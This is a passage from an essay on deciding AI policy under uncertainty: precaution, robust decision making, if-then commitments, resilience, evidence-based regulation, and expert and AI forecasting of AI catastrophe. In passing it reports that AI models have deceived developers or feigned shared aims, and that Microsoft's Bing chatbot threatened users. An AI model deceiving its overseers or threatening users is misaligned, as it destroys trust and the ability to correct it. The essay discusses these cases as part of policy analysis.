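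The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked the strong version in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Strict drug testing protects some patients from side effects, but others die waiting for the drug. Since both strict and lax rules might do serious harm, the principle forbids both and so gives no guidance. Sunstein thought people find it helpful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. The rival column illustrates this, since a government that looks only at dangerous AI will think precaution means delay, and one that looks only at the rival will think it means hurrying. Sunstein still defended a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

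The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that the principle needs a consistency condition. A government decides how much evidence of a danger it requires before acting, then applies the same standard to the side effects of its own precautions. The principle does not support a precaution if there is equally good evidence that the precaution would itself create the kind of danger that justified it. The government should choose the least costly of the precautions that pass this test.

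Steel's version gives guidance on AI. If the evidence that a rival would exploit a delay is as good as the evidence that AI is dangerous, and the harm would be comparable, then a country should not delay alone. It could still support a delay that rivals also observe and that inspectors can verify. I think Steel successfully answers the charge of paralysis, but people still have to agree on the standard of evidence. Almost every policy fails if a plausible story is enough, but requiring past cases would exclude human extinction from consideration.

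Kapoor and Narayanan returned to precaution in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They accept that precaution may sometimes be warranted, but want a stronger justification when a government acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who would not themselves do the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. An emergency order banning the release of certain models would do all three. They also ask supporters of such measures to specify where they would stop, since a government that tried to keep a capability out of everyone's hands would need tighter controls each time the capability became cheaper.

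### Robust decision making

The rules so far take the list of policies as given. Robert Lempert and others at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method called robust decision making that helps people improve the list. People use it to look for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures rather than best in one. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes the method's purpose as making better decisions rather than better predictions.

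RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* sets out a cycle of four steps:

1. The people involved agree on what to include: their goals, the policies under consideration, the uncertainties and the models that connect a policy to its results.
2. Analysts use a computer to try each policy in a large number of futures, each with different assumptions. Lempert speaks of thousands to millions of runs.
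3. They search the results for whatever the failures of a policy have in common.
4. The participants compare what they would gain and lose by choosing each policy. They may also think of a new policy that avoids the failures, and then the cycle starts again.

Lempert describes this as doing the analysis "backwards". A port authority rebuilding a terminal, for example, doesn't know how far the sea will rise. An ordinary analysis would begin with a forecast, and the participants might never agree on how likely a rise of more than a metre this century is. Lempert begins with the plan for the terminal and asks in which futures it would flood. The authority may then find that slightly higher foundations would prevent most of the flooding, and can decide whether they are worth the money.

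The analysis uses probabilities at the end, in a more useful form. Lempert (2020) showed a map from Evan Bloom's study of water management in the Colorado River basin. One axis gives the probability of a business-as-usual future, and the other gives the probability of a future that demands drastic change. The map shows for which combinations of probabilities current management is enough and for which something more may be necessary. People with different expectations can find their own estimates on the map and see whether their disagreement affects the decision. The 9 per cent threshold is a very simple version of such a map.

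In an analysis of AI, participants would probably find that delay fails mainly when rivals are close and don't stop, and that proceeding fails mainly when warning signs come late. They might then consider policies that appear in neither table, such as better monitoring or a delay that begins only when the main rivals agree to it. In *Embedding Some Benefit-Cost Concepts into Decision Support Processes with Deep Uncertainty*, Lempert (2014) hoped that analysts could find actions that hold up across a wide range of ethical and factual views, and that people could then agree on those actions.

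The method is likely to help less with AI than with a port, for two reasons. First, engineers who disagree about the height of the sea can still use one model of the terminal, because they largely agree on how water behaves. Researchers who disagree about AI have no shared model of how a policy would change the chance of catastrophe, and a computer can't find a failure that the model leaves out. Second, Lempert recommends the method for problems with many opportunities to hedge, and there may be few if the worried side is right that a superintelligent system would defeat every partial safeguard.

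### Agreement without shared reasons

People can agree to protect an endangered species for different reasons. Some think humans owe it to nature, while others hope for new medicines. Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement in a 1995 article of that name. The participants settle what to do and leave open the principles that would justify it. He was thinking mainly of judges, who often have to reach a verdict together despite disagreeing about the deepest questions in law.

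In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed agreements of this kind between researchers concerned with present harms from AI, such as discrimination and surveillance, and those concerned with later catastrophes. They thought such agreements suitable when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon, and cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one precedent. For AI, they suggested rules on military uses, measures against disinformation, and norms about publishing research that others could misuse. People worried about fraud and people worried about superintelligence may both want researchers to consider misuse before publishing.

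Stix and Maas acknowledged three drawbacks. Because the parties never examined their reasons, they don't know what would make the agreement break down. They may also stop talking too early and miss a policy that both would have preferred after a longer discussion. Finally, they may agree only on a phrase, such as "developers should ensure responsible AI", that commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas therefore advise tying agreements to specific measures, such as a certificate that requires particular tests.

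One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor shows the promise and the risk of agreeing on policy for different reasons. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects their view of AI as deeply wrong but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because a country facing dangerous AI must not slow its own defences. However, it also argues that the United States and the West should keep control of the technology, while Narayanan and Kapoor want to spread it widely. The two sides could support the same cyber defence budget, then disagree over a bill on whether companies may publish their models.

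### Too early or too late

Time may settle some disputes. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developers' intentions with disastrous results, is similarly "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is.

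If so, it can be worth keeping options open until more is known. A third policy for the first table could be a test that adds 1 to the loss and always reveals whether AI is dangerous. The government then proceeds if AI is safe, for a total loss of 1, and delays if it is dangerous, for a total loss of 51. This is the best policy for everyone who puts the probability of danger between 2 and 80 per cent. The worried researcher, at 20 per cent, would expect a loss of 11 instead of 14. The sceptic, at 0.12 per cent, would still proceed without the test.

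The advantage depends on the quality of the test. If the test misses one danger in three, the worried researcher does slightly better by delaying at once. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found no viable technical method for rigorously quantifying the risk of unforeseen failures in large general-purpose systems, so a government that waits for a reliable estimate may wait a long time. The government also has to consider which choices it can reverse. A company can release a delayed model later, but it cannot take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Delay can also close off options if a rival gains a lead that nobody can overcome.

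David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change its course, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. He recalled that an early British royal commission on the motor car thought the car's worst problem was the dust from untarred roads. He advised preferring decisions that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be wrong.

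The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" over whether to act early or wait for proof. This is Collingridge's dilemma at a faster pace. Cars did their harm gradually and the evidence arrived over decades, whereas AI capabilities may change between the drafting of a law and the day it takes effect. Those who are worried about AI add that the decisive evidence might be the catastrophe itself, when it would be too late to correct the mistake. There are three main proposals for resolving the dilemma.

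### If-then commitments

The first is to decide now what to do later. In an if-then commitment, a company or government promises that if an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024).

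Karnofsky's main example is a model that could act as an expert adviser to someone making a chemical or biological weapon. The commitment's "tripwire" might be that the model gives a greater than 10 per cent chance of success to a malicious person who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Nobody can test this directly, so evaluators use easier tasks, such as answering biology questions. A model that fails these is probably far from the tripwire. If it passes, the developer should act before the capability is clearly present, which leaves a margin for error. A developer that can't stop determined users from getting the advice out of the model, or terrorists from stealing it, should not deploy the model or even store it.

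People can agree to such a commitment without agreeing on probabilities. Someone who expects the capability next year expects strict safeguards next year, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects only to run some tests. Both can sign, and each thinks they have given up little. The idea had spread widely by 2025, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks that year, many built on such commitments.

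People can also disagree about whether the "if" has come true. Karnofsky joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which Karnofsky wrote in February 2026, describes a "grey zone" that the designers had underestimated. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of helping novices build weapons was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial and other efforts, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. There was therefore no single point at which everyone could see that the condition had been met. Karnofsky still thinks the commitments worked as pressure inside the company, and believes Anthropic would not otherwise have made its models so resistant to misuse. As an employee who pushed for looser commitments, Karnofsky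 has an interest in this account, but the admission about the grey zone counts against Karnofsky's own earlier design.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a harsher criticism. It describes commitments people would have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI systems seemed to deceive their developers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done such things, or nearly, and development has continued. This may mean that people get used to alarming behaviour once they have seen it, or that the behaviour turned out less dangerous than people in 2020 would have guessed. Either way, how well a commitment works depends on how well the people who write it foresee which signs matter.

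In a 2024 essay, Karnofsky accepted that early commitments might contain an escape clause, which lets a company stop complying if a competitor outside the agreement is close to building more capable models. Such a clause is sensible for any one company, but it restores the third column of the table, and each company will judge for itself how close the competitor is. Karnofsky concluded that voluntary promises could not keep the risks low in the long run without regulation and probably international coordination.

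### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to prepare society for shocks that nobody can predict. They define resilience as acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They sort the measures into four groups, three of which they call "no regret" policies because they expect them to help however AI develops. One of these three protects democratic foundations such as a free press. Another builds capacity, such as technical expertise in government and research on risks. The third includes early warning systems, defences against known dangers and legal protection for whistleblowers.

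The worked example shows how hard it is for a measure to earn that label. A measure that reduces the loss from proceeding with dangerous AI from 100 to 90 is worth 2 units to someone who puts the danger at 20 per cent, but only about a hundredth of a unit to the sceptic. If adopting it causes a loss of 1 unit, they disagree again. The sceptic will support a measure only if it does almost no harm or if its benefits outweigh its harms even when AI is safe. Better computer security for hospitals meets the second condition, since criminals attack hospitals anyway. So does screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would also hinder a terrorist who had never used AI.

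Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the fourth group is different. It includes open release of models and competition between developers, which would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend these measures, but cautiously and with a readiness to change course. The worried side thinks this is the wrong bet, because a government can't undo the release of a model that people have already downloaded. Narayanan and Kapoor are just as opposed to limiting who can build powerful AI, the measure the worried side favours most. They think such limits would be hard to enforce and would make everyone dependent on a few systems.

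*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that restrictions give governments a few months at most before others catch up, and that governments should use the time to repair their defences. The paper acknowledges the plan's main practical weakness, which is that governments rarely do this. Resilience needs money from legislatures and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies with one order. The deeper objection is that resilience is the capacity to recover from harm, and nobody recovers from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the same defences make extinction less likely. That is true if the attacker is a person with an AI tool, but much less certain if it is an AI system more capable than its defenders.

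### What evidence-based policy can settle

The remaining proposal, which sounds the least controversial, is to base policy on evidence. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that policy should follow scientific understanding, and that the risks behind any "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. They called for research on the risks, more transparency from developers and monitoring of harm. California was then considering a safety bill that many of those calling for evidence opposed. According to Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy*, the subtext was that there was no evidence for catastrophic risks, and that lawmakers should leave them alone until there was.

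Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high standard of evidence can prevent people from collecting the evidence it requires. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also hard to measure, and a lack of past accidents is weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth. Casper and colleagues noted that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had called for more research to postpone regulation. They added that five of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 statement, including a vice-president at Meta, had business affiliations it did not list. These affiliations are a good reason to read the statement carefully, but they do not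 show that its argument is wrong.

Casper and colleagues base their own solution on the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule requiring a nutrition label is procedural. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 aims, including registration of the largest models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of these, and Britain and the United States one each.

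Some developers fear that such rules are the first step towards heavier ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. They are less convincing when they treat the downside of registration as a little extra paperwork. Even a light rule needs a threshold for who must comply, and they admit that computing power, the usual threshold, is a poor proxy for danger.

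The two camps have moved close together on process rules. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it, and they treated disagreement among experts as a reason to find out more. Narayanan, who signed both statements, also recommends "evidence-seeking policies" with Kapoor. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explored public transparency, access for outside researchers and reports of adverse events. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers from many countries, also calls for reporting by frontier developers. This may be the best example so far of an incompletely theorised agreement about AI, since the sceptics expect the reports to show that the fears were exaggerated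 and the worried expect the opposite.

People disagree about how much evidence should be enough to justify a highly committal policy such as a long delay, and more reports will not resolve that disagreement. A government that required proof that AI was more likely dangerous than not before delaying would proceed when the probability of danger was 40 per cent. In the first table, proceeding at that probability has an expected loss of 40, against 23 for delay. Choosing a standard of evidence means deciding which mistake to risk, so people who fear different mistakes will choose different standards even when they have read the same reports.

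## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels on AI

People who have read the same reports on AI can still give very different odds of disaster. Researchers can use forecasting tournaments to see whether argument brings those odds closer together. The largest tournament on human extinction took place in 2022, and since 2025 a standing panel of experts has made new forecasts about AI roughly every month.

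### Asking researchers once

Most of the older figures on expert opinion come from surveys in which researchers answered once and alone. Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, ran the best-known series with colleagues. Their largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

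Small changes in a question could produce very different answers. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. Many respondents had probably never worked out a view, and nobody in such a survey challenges inconsistent answers.

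### Paying people to persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, designed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament so that participants would challenge one another. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts. In the third stage the organisers mixed the two groups, and in the fourth each team read a summary of another team's forecasts and reasons. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

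Forecasting tournaments ordinarily reward accuracy, but they cannot reward a correct forecast of human extinction. The organisers therefore paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds during the four-month tournament.

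In the discussion under the announcement, several participants blamed the format. They had exchanged written comments with mostly anonymous team-mates. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time the details of the original forecast had faded from memory. Another had wanted to set up calls to work out why people disagreed. Fifty-one per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, so many of the people best able to explain the experts' view had left.

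The experts were also an unusual group. About 42 per cent of them had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement regard AI as an extinction threat. The tournament is good evidence that these people did not converge in a slow written debate, but much weaker evidence about AI experts in general or about what people could achieve in a better-run debate, such as the adversarial collaboration the institute organised afterwards.

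Better logistics might not have resolved the disagreement, though. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that part of the disagreement came from different general views of how fragile civilisation is. The people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators. If both groups expect much the same over the next few years, it will be hard to tell from events in that period which group is right.

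The forecasts may depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a separate survey, the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5 per cent when people gave a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions. But even a much smaller effect could be as large as the gap between those two groups.

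### Who predicted the short run better?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts. AI had advanced faster than almost everyone expected. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

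| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared distance between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

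$$B=(p-o)^2$$

A lower score is better. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3 per cent scores 0.95 and the experts' forecast of 8.6 per cent scores 0.84. Someone who knew nothing about the subject and said 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

Over all the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts expected faster change in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

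Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This is evidence for relying on forecasters. But individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

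The median of the group's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, though it still did not clearly beat the trend. We would expect this gain from Condorcet's theorem when people's errors are partly independent. But nearly everyone underestimated AI, and taking the median cannot correct an error that widely shared.

The institute also found that forecasters' short-range accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of each risk by 2100. Goldman thought track records were a novice's best evidence for choosing between rival experts, but here they give a novice almost no reason to prefer 0.38 per cent to 3 per cent, or the reverse. The AI results are a reason to take the experts more seriously on how fast AI will advance, but someone can expect rapid progress and still think that people will keep control of AI.

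Even the passage of the whole century would hardly settle the matter. Suppose someone today finds the two estimates equally credible, and humanity then reaches 2100 without an extinction caused by AI. The superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 99.62 per cent and the experts 97 per cent, so the evidence favours the superforecasters by a factor of

$$\frac{0.9962}{0.97}\approx 1.03$$

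The observer's confidence in the superforecasters' number should rise from 50 per cent to about 50.7 per cent. Extinction would be much stronger evidence for the experts' number, but no one would survive to update on it.

We will learn a little more about the speed of progress from questions that resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The superforecasters put the chance of Bostrom saying this at 1 per cent, and the experts put it at 9 per cent.

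### A panel that keeps answering

In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to follow the same people's forecasts for several years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of frontier AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The paper's co-authors include Narayanan, the sceptic, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments first identified superforecasters.

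In the panel's first three surveys, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, as did the different kinds of expert. The large gap in 2022 may therefore be partly due to who volunteered for a tournament about extinction. However, the panel's first surveys were about AI's progress and use, on which the earlier groups had also disagreed less. The disagreement on the panel was mainly between individuals rather than groups. Murphy and colleagues estimated that about half of the total variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If a minister hears very different forecasts from an economist and a computer scientist, their professions are unlikely to be the reason.

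The median expert also expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. A forecast about mathematics soon tested that caution.

### Ten per cent by 2027

In August and September 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved only one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median forecast of 277 experts was 10 per cent by the end of 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. The most optimistic quarter gave at least 50 per cent for 2030, and the least optimistic quarter gave 10 per cent or less.

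Panelists who gave high forecasts often explained them by citing Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that a solution might be a year or a year and a half away. Those who gave low forecasts tended to ignore his statement or dismiss it as company talk. They argued that the problems required new concepts, whereas AI was good at applying known techniques. One specialist wrote that current AI did not seem able to do such creative mathematics "at all".

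AI systems then helped solve two of the problems within about a year. On 8 September 2026, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that OpenAI had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up". On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Mint's *AI helped crack a 167 year-old math hypothesis* reports that Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's AI system, produced 17 million lines of computer-checked logic.

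Even so, people who said the event was very unlikely by 2027 may be scored as correct. Under the panel's rules, the answer is "No" unless the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that someone has found a solution. If AI only assisted, a majority of five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and another co-author of the panel's first paper, explained Clay's rules in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Clay requires at least two years to pass after publication, as well as general acceptance among mathematicians, so a solution had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. Mayland put the probability at 2 per cent for the end of 2027, 40 per cent for 2030 and 80 per cent for 2040.

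In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), Clay called the problem "apparently" settled and its own procedure "deliberately unhurried". In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, it celebrated the Riemann proof but expected that reaching "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. A result published in September 2026 cannot complete the two years before September 2028, so on Mayland's reading the question for 2027 will resolve as "No". Someone could reply that the panel's rules require a credible report from Clay and do not mention the prize, so a clear enough statement before the deadline might count.

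So the 10 per cent is a poor test of how well the experts foresaw AI's abilities, because some of them were forecasting the mathematics and others the procedure. The forecast for 2030 is a better test. Someone who knew about the two-year rule would have needed a proof by the end of 2028, and two arrived more than two years before then. A median of 20 per cent looks too low, even though some panelists may have remembered that Clay took more than seven years to recognise the only earlier solution. Even in the summer of 2026, a few months before the event, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten.

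### A percentage that was not a probability

Another of the panel's questions caused confusion for a different reason. The organisers described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people in most fields. The experts predicted what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that each scenario fitted best. Their average answers were 23 per cent for rapid progress and 28 per cent for slow. The institute at first presented these figures as the average expert's probability of each scenario, rather than as predicted shares of the panel.

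Critics, including a blogger who writes as titotal, pointed out that the expected share of a future vote is different from the probability of an outcome. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25 per cent. A colleague who thinks rapid progress has a 25 per cent chance of happening, and expects everyone to call it rapid if it does and nobody to if it doesn't, may also answer 25 per cent as an average.

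The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the point and changed the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*. It now says that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This was a small success for deliberation, because outsiders found an error, explained it in public and persuaded the institute to correct it.

A second criticism, which is harder to answer, is that panelists had no option slower than the "slow" world, even though that world contains robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes and AI-made songs as good as a major label's releases. In its defence, the institute asked panelists only for the best match, so someone who expected stagnation could still choose "slow". But calling so much progress slow may have influenced what people regarded as normal.

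### How the panel moved in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave, nine months apart, to a question about how important AI will be by 2040. On the scale used, 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. The public's average hardly changed, at 7.25. About three-quarters of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

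The tournament's organisers had hoped for a different kind of convergence. Nobody paid the panelists to persuade each other, and the most likely explanation is that they had all watched nine more months of AI progress. Shared experience may help people agree on questions where new evidence keeps appearing, even though argument has not brought them to agree about extinction.

The panelists may still be underestimating how fast AI is advancing. In the same survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, they forecast the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result when the survey opened was an hour and a half, and the experts' median forecast for December was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported a result of 3 hours and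 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of it happening before 2039. The definition of AGI is demanding, requiring AI to outperform nine in ten professionals on almost all of the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times their cost. An expert can therefore give a late date for AGI and still expect AI to become very powerful, or dangerous, much sooner.

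### What the panel expects to go wrong

In May and June 2026 the panel turned to disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The experts estimated the chance that AI would cause one, separately for worlds of slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. These are the medians:

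| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists gave similar reasons for the difference, saying that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would serve as warnings. Some expected such disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

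The experts estimated the danger if AI progress turns out to be slow, not the effect of a policy to slow it, so their answers don't show that such a policy would cut the danger to a fifth. Progress might be slow because the technology turns out to be difficult, which would also make it easier to control. Or it might be slow because one government restrained its own companies while a rival carried on. The danger could be very different in these two cases, though both count as slow. The "slow" description is also becoming harder to apply. In it, scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run laboratories, and AI rarely solves difficult problems in a new way, which fits badly with the proofs of autumn 2026.

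These figures also look very low beside those from the Delphi study of 272 participants, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, those experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause catastrophe by 2030. But they counted as a catastrophe anything that killed over a million people, caused losses above $100 billion or did civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single cyberattack could count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study and still be thousands of times too small to count in the panel's survey. The two groups may therefore disagree much less than the headlines suggest.

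The panel also gave much higher probabilities for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent and the public 35. Superforecasters were therefore more worried than experts on this question, although they had been the less worried group in 2022. People who disagree about extinction may still agree that serious accidents are likely, which would give them a common reason to prepare.

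### AI forecasters catch up

Good human forecasters are slow and expensive, which limits how often a parliament or a citizens' assembly could use them. AI may remove that limit. An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model with added software that divides a question into parts, researches each part and combines the results. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked one such system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. The system gave a 7 per cent chance, a competing system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave between 5 and 10 per cent.

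In 2026 the best AI systems became about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve soon. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to humans and machines (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). The forecasting site Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By the summer of 2026 their lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot.

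Results from ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, support the same conclusion. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Its *Not So Fast* argued that the institute was comparing constantly improving AI with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. The company has an obvious commercial interest, but the weakness is real. The Metaculus contests avoid it because people and bots forecast the same events at the same time, and there too the two performed at similar levels.

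Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that chance limits how accurate forecasts can be and that good forecasters have almost reached that limit, so they would expect a tie. If AI systems clearly outperform these forecasters over the next few years, that would count against their broader view that AI has little room to surpass people in most abilities.

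A year before writing *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, doubted that language models could compete with human forecasters. In the article, he credits their speed for the change. A system can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week, so it can look up past frequencies where a human forecaster would rely on judgement. This advantage is greatest when past frequencies are available.

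### Questions that resolve too late

Forecasters have no such past frequencies for human extinction, and 2100 is far beyond the range at which anyone has shown much skill. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away, which is impressive but still covers less than a year. Good Judgment noted in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the AI systems' results also came mostly from the shortest time horizons.

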